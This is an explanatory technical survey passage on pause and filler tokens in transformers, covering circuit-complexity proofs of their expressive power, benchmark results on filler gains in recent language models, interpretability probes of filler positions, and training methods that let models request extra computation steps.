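*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves which of these problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve. This depends on precision, the number of bits the network uses to store each number. "Polynomially many pauses" means the number of pauses can grow as a power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

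| Precision | No pauses | Polynomially many pauses | Strict gain proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Only part of AC0 | Exactly AC0 | Yes |
| Growing with log n | At most TC0 | Exactly TC0 | No |

In the proof, the pauses act as the gates and wires of a circuit. For example, the circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃ has two gates and four wires, two leading into each gate, so the transformer needs six pauses. Each pause's position information specifies which gate or wire it stands for and what it connects to. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. In the first, each wire position copies the value at its source. In the second, each gate position averages the values on its wires, and the feedforward network turns the average into a 0 or a 1.

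With inputs 0, 1 and 0, the OR gate receives 0 and 1. Their average is above zero, so the gate outputs 1. For an AND gate, the wires first flip their values, and the gate outputs 1 only if the average of the flipped values is exactly zero. Its inputs of 1 and 0 become 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the circuit outputs 0. The transformer uses four layers to simulate two circuit layers. A bigger circuit of the same depth would need more pause tokens but no more layers.

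Conversely, London and Kanade show that circuits of the same class can compute everything such a transformer can, so the match is exact. Counting gates shows that pauses strictly increase what a transformer can compute at fixed precision. Without pauses, a circuit whose size is some fixed power of n can reproduce the transformer, and AC0 contains problems that need more gates than that.

This proof allows a separate network for each input length n, with no rule connecting the networks. If a single simple procedure has to generate them all, London and Kanade prove a strict gain only for a given depth and with a quasi-polynomial number of pauses, which grows faster than any power of n. One such number is 2 to the power (log₂ n)², which is about 10³⁰ for an input of 1,024 tokens.

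At logarithmic precision, they could not prove that pauses add anything. A proof would need a problem in TC0 that the smaller circuits matching a transformer without pauses cannot solve, and theorists know very few ways to prove that a problem is hard for threshold circuits. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) lists proving super-polynomial lower bounds for TC0 as a central open problem. Even for two-layer circuits, the best lower bound in *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) is only about n^2.5.

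The unproved case, logarithmic precision, is closer to most real models. It means having roughly enough bits to count the input positions, and London and Kanade note that ordinary 32-bit numbers nearly always have enough for any realistic input. The strict gain applies more naturally to models whose internal values have been compressed to a few bits, so the paper's title somewhat overstates its results.

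### Padding, looping and chain of thought

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, reach TC0 in a different way, using the same parameters for every input length. Their construction relies on the fact that logical formulas can describe every problem in TC0. 3SUM, for instance, is the problem of deciding whether there exist positions i, j and k whose numbers add up to zero. A formula with three variables over n positions has n³ possible assignments, and the construction gives each assignment its own blank token. The transformer evaluates the formula at each token for that token's i, j and k. Later layers then combine the results, one "there exists" at a time, by counting how many of the relevant tokens have the value true.

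For 12 numbers, this takes 12³ = 1,728 blank tokens, whereas the pair-by-pair method takes 66. The construction is general and isn't designed to minimize the number of tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal also show that padding can make up for reading from left to right. With ℓ layers and an input of n tokens, ℓ × n blank tokens let a left-to-right transformer reproduce one in which every position has access to the whole input. In a 32-layer model, the Boardwalk question would need 384 blank tokens.

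These proofs use simplified transformers, and results of this kind can change with small details of the model. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that, with polynomial padding, precision and depth affect what a transformer can compute. The type of attention and the size of the vectors do not, provided that each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others.

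More padding can't replace depth. London and Kanade prove that, at fixed precision, transformers with any given number of layers can solve fewer problems than some deeper transformers, even when both get polynomially many pauses. Looping adds depth by running a block of layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of repetitions grows with log n, a padded transformer can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that this problem lies outside TC0.

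According to earlier work that London and Kanade cite, chain of thought with polynomially many written steps lets a transformer solve every problem in P, the class an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. At fixed precision, this is certainly more than a transformer can do with pauses, because parity is in P but not in AC0. At logarithmic precision, the advantage over pauses depends on the unproved belief that TC0 is smaller than P.

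Theorists place the problem of tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps outside TC0 on similar grounds. A model that writes down the new order after every swap has to work out only one swap at a time. Pause tokens give a model more positions to compute in, but they don't let it feed an order it has worked out back into the first layer.

### Learning parity

London and Kanade also trained small transformers on parity, with 2 layers, 4 attention heads and strings of 20 to 300 bits. Without pauses, the accuracy of a left-to-right model fell to chance by 100 bits. When they let every position attend to the whole string, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits. A left-to-right model with one pause per input bit did better than both.

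This experiment does not test their theorem about a strict gain, because the theorem is about fixed precision and the experiment used ordinary precision. At fixed precision, no fixed-depth transformer can compute parity on long enough strings, even with polynomially many pauses. London and Kanade had tried training heavily compressed models, but the training was unstable.

The models also had to be given, in effect, half of the solution during training. When trained only on the final answer, none did better than chance at any length. London and Kanade therefore added labels, which they call hints, to train pause position j to output whether the string contained at least j ones. Gate j computes exactly this in the first layer of the two-layer circuit.

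The left-to-right model without pauses received different hints. At each position it had to output the parity of the bits so far, which is the original problem on a shorter string, so the hints helped little. Some of the difference between this model and the one with pauses may therefore come from the hints. The model in which every position sees the whole string is a fairer comparison because it had the same hints as the model with pauses. It did nearly as well up to 200 bits, so much of the benefit of pauses probably came from adding positions that could see the whole input.

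### From possible to learned

A theorem about what a network can express guarantees that suitable parameters exist, but training still has to find them. Without intermediate labels, both 3SUM and parity provided little training signal. A network that computes half of the pair sums correctly may still get the final answer wrong, so the loss hardly rewards partial progress. London and Kanade leave open whether training can reach the full power that their theorems describe.

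Yet Goyal and colleagues got their gains without labels at the pauses. Language may be easier to learn from than parity, because a small improvement in one vector can make the next word slightly more likely and immediately lower the loss. Part of the gain may also come from how pauses change training, as Kim and colleagues argue. Scale may matter as well, since *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that some large open-weight models improve on certain tasks when given meaningless tokens they were never trained to use.

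The theorems don't explain these gains directly, because they describe how the number of pauses grows with the length of the input. Goyal and colleagues used 10 or 50 pauses regardless of the question's length. For a 100-token question, n² is 10,000, and London and Kanade acknowledge that a theoretical gain may take many times more pauses than input tokens. The proofs do support the more general expectation that pauses should help with problems that split into parallel parts but should not make up for missing sequential steps.

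None of the theorems addresses whether a model can tell that its computation is finished. Merrill and Sabharwal make the number of blank tokens depend only on the input's length, so a list of 12 numbers gets the same padding whether the first pair has a match or no pair does. The network must answer yes or no once, at the end, even if there are too few pauses. When Pfau and colleagues gave their trained model fewer dots, it still output true or false but was wrong more often.

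A transformer could in principle check whether it had enough steps for 3SUM by comparing the number of pauses with the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, a simple calculation within TC0. But the training loss never rewarded the model for noticing that it needed more pauses. This check is harder for the Boardwalk question, because no formula gives the number of steps it takes to recall the name of a band.

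## Filler tokens in models never trained to use them

Filler tokens are ordinary but meaningless text, such as dots or counting, placed between a question and its answer. Pfau and colleagues had to show a small network correct intermediate results during training before it could use dots to compute. If ordinary text doesn't teach the same skill, a standard language model should gain nothing from filler, and tests on 2023 models mostly found no gain. Researchers have since found that many large models answer more questions correctly after filler, although, as far as outsiders know, no developer trained them to use it.

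### The early null result

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether written reasoning improves a model's answers because of its content or because the additional tokens give the model more computation. They replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with a row of "..." tokens, varying the row's length from zero to that of the longest of 100 reasoning samples for the same question.

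The dots did not raise accuracy on any of eight multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had rarely seen rows of dots in training. Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of written reasoning.

These results come from only one model, and most of the tasks were a weak test. Written reasoning raised accuracy by more than five points only on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, where it went from 28% to 43%. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without reasoning, so the dots could hardly have raised it.

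### Gains in later models

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, ran a similar test on about 20 models, most of them newer. The main dataset was 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from middle-school contests. Greenblatt showed each model ten solved examples, told it to reply with only a number, and put a line counting from 1 to 300 after the problem. For Anthropic's models, he also supplied the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so they couldn't reason in writing first.

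Counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%, a net gain of about 53 problems. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in ten million. Dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well as counting. Longer filler helped more, up to a point. Opus 4.5 scored 49.0% when it counted to 30 and 51.5% when it counted to 1,000. The older Opus 4 peaked at 44.0% with 300 numbers and fell to 40.6% with 3,000. Too many pauses had similarly reduced the performance of the models of Goyal and colleagues.

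A reader suggested that the prompt's wording might have caused the gain, since it described the filler as extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt then varied the wording for Opus 4.5 and found that the gain came from the tokens themselves. Accuracy was 51.1% with the original explanation, 50.4% with no explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt described the numbers as "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but none followed, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as the baseline without filler.

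Repeating the problem had a similar effect. With five copies in a row and no filler, Opus 4.5 scored 51.2%. A copy isn't strictly filler, because it has content. Each word in the second copy comes after the whole first copy, so its vector can include information that was unavailable at that word's original position. This may be why some models gained from copies but hardly at all from counting.

These are some of Greenblatt's results, in percent:

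| Model | Competition, no filler | Counting to 300 | Five copies | Arithmetic, no filler | Counting to 100 | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
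| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

(Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.1% without copies in the run that tested copies, so its gain there was 6.6 points.)

Greenblatt tested counting on 17 models. On the competition problems, six clearly improved, all from Anthropic or Google. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3 improved by about two points, which is weak evidence in a test of so many models. The others, including all the oldest ones, showed no reliable change. The oddest result was on arithmetic, where counting cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%. Greenblatt offers no explanation.

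The gains are small compared with those from written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so counting to 300 gave only about an eighth of the improvement that reasoning did. Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a strong high-school contestant. By those estimates, repeating the problem let the more capable models solve problems that take about 1.3 times as long, though this figure depends on how accurate the estimates are.

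It is somewhat surprising that filler helps with arithmetic at all, since pauses add width and these problems need depth. One of Greenblatt's examples is

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)),

where // means division rounded down. It has six operations. Five of them form a chain, from −35 × 23 = −805 through −27, 1,836 and −1,901 to the answer, 2,034. Only 77 − −56 = 133 can be worked out separately. But a model with many layers may have enough depth for a chain of five and still make mistakes in the individual steps, and a step such as 35 × 23 does split into parts (35 × 20 and 35 × 3) that separate positions could handle. Greenblatt's results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic, even in the word problems.

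### Thirteen models and one misleading gain

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. Each model got ten solved examples, and the filler was counting from 1 to 100. The scores are again in percent:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
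|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
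| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic is probably not real, or at least much smaller. Some models ignored the instruction to answer immediately and wrote out their reasoning first, and the researchers discarded those replies. Models are more likely to reason first on hard problems, so discarding these replies leaves easier problems and raises the score. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to produce the counting itself, it reasoned in about 90% of its replies, which left roughly 100 of 1,000 problems to score.

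Baherwani and colleagues could measure the effect of discarding replies that contained reasoning for Opus 4.5. When they didn't start its replies, the model reasoned in 61% of them and got 67.4% of the remaining problems right. When they started each reply with "Answer:", almost none contained reasoning, and accuracy was 57.0%. Discarding replies had therefore added about ten points. They couldn't make this correction for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic's interface doesn't let developers start its replies. The 7-point gain on multiplication is more credible, because its margin of error is the one expected if nearly all 1,000 replies counted.

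The smaller changes in the table are also less certain than the reported margins of error suggest. Baherwani and colleagues describe these margins as 95% confidence intervals, but for 1,000 problems they match a single standard error, so the true intervals are about twice as wide. With the wider intervals, none of the losses is clearly more than chance, but several gains are, including those of Opus 4.5 on both tasks and of DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on multiplication. The last two models did no better with filler on arithmetic, where they got most problems wrong, so a model may need some ability at a task before filler helps.

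### Inside the filler positions

These tests show that filler can raise accuracy, but not what a model does with it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks examined the internals of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. They chose tasks with a known intermediate value so that they could search for that value at the filler positions.

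| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Chained equations | bec = 50, cad = 2 × bec − 21; what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

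The researchers gave Kimi K2 an easier version of the equations. In the first task, they kept only facts that the model could supply in at least three of four tries when asked for each one alone. DeepSeek V3 could recall Mozart's age at death and could presumably add 93 to 35, but without filler tokens it often failed to do both before its first output token.

With counting as filler, DeepSeek V3 went from a wrong answer to a right one on 135 of the 1,500 questions that asked for the sum of two facts. Its net gain was only about three percentage points, so roughly 90 right answers must have become wrong.

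Brauer and colleagues first measured where attention went. At the position that produces the answer, 70–90% of attention went to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler, and the rest went to the question and any filler. Without filler, DeepSeek V3's attention to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40 of about 60. With filler, it fell to 3–4% in that layer, and the filler received 13% with ten dots and 18% with 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to earlier filler. Much of the information therefore seems to travel from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

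To see what the filler positions contained, the researchers used a logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to the residual stream at a given position and layer, skipping the remaining layers. That step turns a vector into a score for every token. If the question is about tungsten and carbon, a high score for "74" at a filler dot suggests that the model has retrieved tungsten's atomic number there.

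On questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots, the first fact was easiest to read at the very start of the filler. At the best position and layer, it was the highest-scoring number in 78.7% of cases. The second fact was easiest to read at a later dot, where it scored highest in 57.8% of cases. Their sum appeared at the answer position, just before the end of the network, in 88.5% of cases. Kimi K2 had the same general layout.

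The chained equations show how this differs from written reasoning. In the table's example, the model has to go from 50 to 100, then to 79, 158 and finally 129. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared in its vectors just before it wrote that value down. With dots instead, the values appeared across the filler positions, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. The same order occurs at the answer position when there is no filler. The model apparently runs its usual single-pass calculation across more positions, which fits the view that filler adds width but not depth. Brauer and colleagues caution that they made this comparison by eye, on a single task.

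A value that a lens can read might still have no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the keys and values cached at one question's filler positions, which later positions can read, with those from another question. For example, the experiment runs "Mozart's age at death plus 93" (128) and "the atomic number of silicon plus 93" (107), replaces the first question's cached filler with the second's, and lets the model answer the first question. If the filler carries nothing specific to the question, the swap should make no difference.

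In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the transplant moved the second question's answer from about 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model output that answer in 13% of pairs. In the same test on 409 pairs of equations, the second answer moved from 236th to 15th, and the model output it in 6% of pairs. For sums of two facts, Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 of 53 positions where the first fact was readable through the lens, which produced 93% of the shift from transplanting all 53.

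The filler positions therefore hold information about the question that the answer depends on. But full swaps are uncommon, so the model must also get information by other routes, probably including its remaining direct attention to the question. The transplants don't show that the filler's effect on the answer accounts for all of the gain in accuracy.

### Both facts and no sum

The errors may be more informative than the successes. With ten filler dots, DeepSeek V3 got 756 of 1,000 sums of two facts wrong. For each question, Brauer and colleagues combined the lens readings from all the filler positions and the upper half of the layers into one ranking of numbers, then checked how often the correct values ranked in the top two.

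| Model and outcome | Both facts in the top two | Correct sum in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, right answers | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong answers | 55.4% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2, right answers | 72.4% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2, wrong answers | 81.8% | 0.7% |

When the models answered incorrectly, the vectors usually contained both facts but not their sum. For tungsten and carbon, they would contain 74 and 6 but not 80. The facts were even easier to find than on correct answers. The researchers attribute this to the sum taking one of the top two places on correct answers, which displaces a fact. They conclude that the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

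The absence of the correct sum partly restates the error. The ranking includes the last layers, where the model's upcoming answer is visible, and a model about to output 81 is unlikely to give "80" a high score there. The model could still have computed 80 somewhere in the filler and lost it later, but the readings show little sign of this. Even among the top ten numbers, the correct sum appeared in only 15% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, compared with 54% of its right ones. The presence of both facts is the stronger part of the result, because a wrong answer doesn't imply it.

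Writing out intermediate results should help with these questions. A model that wrote down 74 and 6 would have only a simple addition left. By contrast, adding 50 dots as filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task by only three points.

When the task was to give the last letter of a capital city, some other errors apparently occurred because the model had failed to retrieve the city's name. The lens found the name less often on wrong answers than on right ones (48% compared with 58% for DeepSeek V3, and 42% compared with 58% for Kimi K2). If the model had never stored the name, "I don't know" would be the better reply.

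Both kinds of error look the same in the output, where the model gives a wrong number or letter. Brauer and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew the correct intermediate values and could look for them. They did not test whether the model has an internal signal of unanswerability, which would indicate that something is missing. The errors also do not show that the model would have been unable to decline, because the prompt required an immediate answer and nothing else.

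### Filler that cannot see the question

An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows that the simplest explanation for these gains, that the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, is incomplete. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, and counting raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. They then blocked attention from the filler positions to everything before them, including the problem. Accuracy was still 60.7%, even though the filler could no longer hold any information about the numbers.

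Positions after the filler could still attend to both the filler and the problem. The researchers suggest that filler might change how the model spreads its attention, or might help by moving the answer to a later position. Either effect would be the same for every problem, more like a change in the prompt's wording than additional thinking time. The exact figures are uncertain, since a second run of the comparison started from a different baseline, 41.8%, and the researchers do not explain why. But the gain persisted in that run too, at 47.2% before the block and 48.8% after it.

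This explanation doesn't fit every model. Filler placed before the question can't attend to it either, so a general effect of this kind might be expected to work there too. Baherwani and colleagues tried both placements with Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" as filler. On multiplication, filler raised the score by 8.9 points when placed after the problem and by 1.6 when placed before. On arithmetic, it raised the score by 6.7 points when placed after the problem and lowered it by 1.6 when placed before. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 gained nothing from filler before the question. The two tests aren't equivalent, since filler before the question can also affect how the model processes it, but they suggest that Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B benefit from filler in different ways.

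The kind of filler also matters more than it would if only the number of positions counted. Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds, including prime numbers, animal names, US states and digits of π. For Opus 4.5, almost all helped and none hurt. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the kinds that hurt most when the prompt had no solved examples tended to help most when it had five or ten, and vice versa. In *Reading Between the Dots*, scrambled numbers and letters helped DeepSeek V3 about ten points less than the same symbols in order.

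The most extreme case was Qwen3.5-397B, which got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right with ten solved examples and no filler when run on the researchers' own hardware. The same model scored 99.3% through a commercial service. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised its score by 1.5 points, the repeated word "pause" lowered it by 78.9 points, and animal names lowered it to zero. At least part of the decline was unrelated to multiplication, because after a list of animals the model often abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length.

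A model could still do useful computation over filler tokens even if the benefit depends on the kind of filler. Words such as "dog" and "seven" already have other uses, a problem Goyal and colleagues avoided by using a new token, and a model may have more trouble using positions where the token brings in other associations. Baherwani and colleagues found some support for this when they asked Qwen3-235B to count the variables in short programs. Animal names helped a lot, and Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. A linear probe on the average vector over the filler predicted the correct count 70% of the time with animals, 55% with Fibonacci numbers, and 56% without filler, compared with 20% for guessing. The vectors contained more information about the answer with the more helpful filler, although the probe doesn't show that the model used that information.

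### Longer reasoning with the same content

In all these tests, the model had to answer without written reasoning. Most models now write out their reasoning on hard questions, which already puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the question and the answer. Additional tokens could still help by giving the model more computation, whatever their content. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested this with 25 models.

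Models write more on problems they find difficult, so simply comparing long and short solutions would be misleading. For a small Qwen model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. Wang and Reid therefore sampled many solutions to the same problem from the same model, and paired a shorter one with another at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A second language model judged whether the plans matched. They did not rewrite or pad the solutions, so both solutions in a pair were text the model would naturally produce.

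On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the longer solutions of 13 reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the shorter ones, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 0. Five models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model were an exception, and their longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate. Models without reasoning training showed no clear difference on MATH-500, but on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the longer solutions of two of these models were 4.6 and 7.9 points more accurate. The result for the 13 reasoning models was about the same when a stronger judge decided which plans matched.

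Wang and Reid then examined the additional text. Restating or elaborating a step was no more common when the longer solution won than when it lost, but checking a result was more common in the wins, both for the DeepSeek group and for the other reasoning models. So where longer solutions were better, the benefit seems to have come from verification rather than the number of tokens.

In their other experiment, which is closer to a filler test, they padded short written solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning and had six models complete them. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Solutions of similar length that spelled out the reasoning did better than the padded ones in every model, by 2 to 25 points.

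This limits how far the filler results extend but doesn't contradict them. A hundred extra positions can help a model that has to answer straight after a short question, because it has few positions to compute with. A model that has already written 500 tokens of reasoning has much less to gain from another 250. Wang and Reid acknowledge that their design cannot show that additional computation has no effect, only that length alone is not enough to explain why reasoning helps.

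### The dispute over "meta-cognition"

Greenblatt described the gains from filler as "(very basic) meta-cognition" without written reasoning. Several readers questioned the term in the comments. One thought the model was probably just doing more operations in parallel, which did not sound like meta-cognition to that reader. Another suggested that it might be trying several strategies, which would raise its chance of finding a good one. Greenblatt replied that the term meant "somewhat flexibly deciding what to think about", and conceded that a different term would probably have been better.

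Even in Greenblatt's narrower sense, the accuracy figures don't settle the matter, because any useful computation at the filler positions would raise accuracy. The layout that Brauer and colleagues found is better evidence. Nothing in a row of identical dots indicates where each fact should go, yet DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 each put the two facts at different positions, so they do divide the work. It is less certain that they do so flexibly, since always processing facts in the order of the question would produce the same layout. A better test would be whether a model gives more positions to whichever fact is harder to retrieve, but nobody has reported one.

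Meta-cognition more often means knowing what one does and doesn't know, such as noticing that one hasn't worked out a sum or can't recall a city's name. None of these experiments measured that. In nearly all of them, the researchers chose the amount of filler, required an answer and counted the correct ones.

In the test that came closest to letting a model delay its own answer, Kimi K2.5, a later version of Kimi K2, wrote the filler itself. Its accuracy on the chained equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with counting, so a model can benefit from filler that it produces. But it was copying solved examples that all had the same amount of filler before the answer. In 21% of its attempts it skipped the dots and answered immediately, and Brauer and colleagues do not report whether those problems were easier.

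## Training a model to ask for more steps

Fixed-pause training gives every question in a task the same delay. If the delay is ten pauses, a model that could answer after two must still process all ten, and it can't request more if it needs thirty. Training never rewards the model for being ready early. A developer could instead place pauses only where the model seems to have difficulty, or train the model to signal when it is ready to answer.

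### Pauses before unlikely words

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning*, use the model's uncertainty to place the pauses. For each training problem, the model first processes the correct worked solution, and a program records the probability the model gives each token. The program inserts one pause before each of the five least likely tokens, and the model then trains on the altered solution. As in fixed-pause training, the loss excludes the prediction of the pauses themselves. The method adds one forward pass through the network to each training step.

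They tested three models on school mathematics (GSM8K), algebra questions with five options (AQUA-RAT) and short Python programs (MBPP). The scores are in percent:

| Model | Task | No pauses | Five pauses after the question | Pauses before the five least likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | GSM8K | 51.6 | 52.4 | 56.3 |
| | AQUA-RAT | 40.2 | 41.4 | 43.4 |
| | MBPP | 14.0 | 10.4 | 17.4 |
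| Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) | GSM8K | 78.8 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
| | AQUA-RAT | 62.5 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| | MBPP | 32.2 | 29.6 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | GSM8K | 65.0 | 63.8 | 66.9 |
| | AQUA-RAT | 70.7 | 72.2 | 70.0 |
| | MBPP | 12.6 | 11.0 | 14.0 |

The method did better than ordinary fine-tuning in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and did slightly worse in two. Phi-2 gained 3 to 5 points on every task, but the differences for the two larger models were all under 2 points. Llama 3's gain on MBPP was 7 programs out of 500.

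Placement mattered in these short training runs. Pauses at random places cut Phi-2's MBPP score from 14% to zero. Pauses after every word lowered all three models to 17–20% on AQUA-RAT, no better than guessing among the five options. Galashov and colleagues later put pauses after every token and improved results, but they trained on billions of tokens, whereas the GSM8K runs here used 5,610 problems.

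Kim, Kim and Thorne attribute their gains mainly to training rather than to extra computation. An unfamiliar pause makes an already unlikely token even harder to predict, which raises the loss on that token, so training adjusts the network more strongly. They compare this to focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss on a token of probability p by (1 − p)^γ. With γ = 2, a token with probability 0.9 contributes 1% of its usual loss, while a token with probability 0.1 contributes 81%.

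The method has worked less well elsewhere. Kim and colleagues, whose own method puts pauses at the boundaries between reasoning steps, tried it on Qwen3-1.7B with the same number of pauses as their other versions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the average code score rose by 1.7 points, but the average mathematics score fell by 5.0. On GSM8K, where Phi-2 had gained the most, accuracy dropped from 82.4% to 68.0%. The two teams trained on different mathematics data, which may explain part of the difference in results.

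A low probability is also a poor guide to where more computation would help. In one solution to a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, the program put pauses inside the name "Janet" and after the word "sells". A solution can begin in many equally good ways, so more computation can't reveal which one the writer chose.

The model also doesn't learn to request a pause. The program finds the unlikely tokens by looking at the correct solution, which isn't available for a new question. In a preliminary experiment, Kim, Kim and Thorne trained Phi-2 to predict the pauses as if they were ordinary words. Its GSM8K accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same set of runs and 56.3% when the loss excluded the pauses. Learning to predict pauses that a program has placed apparently doesn't teach a model to use them.

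### A choice at every step

Galashov and colleagues devised Catch Your Breath (CYB), a loss that scores a model's request for more steps by how the prediction changes afterwards. It uses no examples of where to pause.

The method inserts M − 1 pauses after each real token, which gives the model up to M steps to predict the next token. Suppose the text so far ends with "the Boardwalk", the next word is "club", and there are three pauses. The model then makes four predictions of the next word, one at the position of "Boardwalk" and one at each pause. Its vocabulary includes an added don't-know output, which moves the prediction on to the next step when selected. The first other token the model selects is its answer, and the later steps don't count. At step M the method sets the probability of the don't-know output to zero, so the model must answer.

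Let d_i be the probability of the don't-know output at step i, and t_i the probability that the model picks the correct token if it answers there. To answer at step i, the model must have requested more time at every earlier step and then stop. The probability of this is

s_i = d_1 × d_2 × … × d_{i−1} × (1 − d_i), with d_M = 0.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the expected accuracy:

L = −log(s_1 γ_1 t_1 + s_2 γ_2 t_2 + … + s_M γ_M t_M).

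The discount factors γ_i can reduce the weight of later answers, but in the main experiments they are all 1. The sum is then the total probability that the procedure produces the correct token. CYB's loss is therefore an ordinary next-token loss for the whole procedure, so its perplexity can be compared directly with that of other models.

Here is a case with four steps and no discount.

| Step | Requests more time (d) | Answers here (s) | Correct if it answers here (t) | s × t |
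|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.048 |

The expected accuracy is 0.38 and the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. The model answers too early here. Raising d_1 from 0.8 to 0.9 would move probability from the first step to the more accurate later ones, raising expected accuracy to 0.415 and lowering the loss to 0.88. If the model always waited until step 3, the loss would be 0.51. Waiting longer would not change the loss, because the fourth step is no more accurate than the third.

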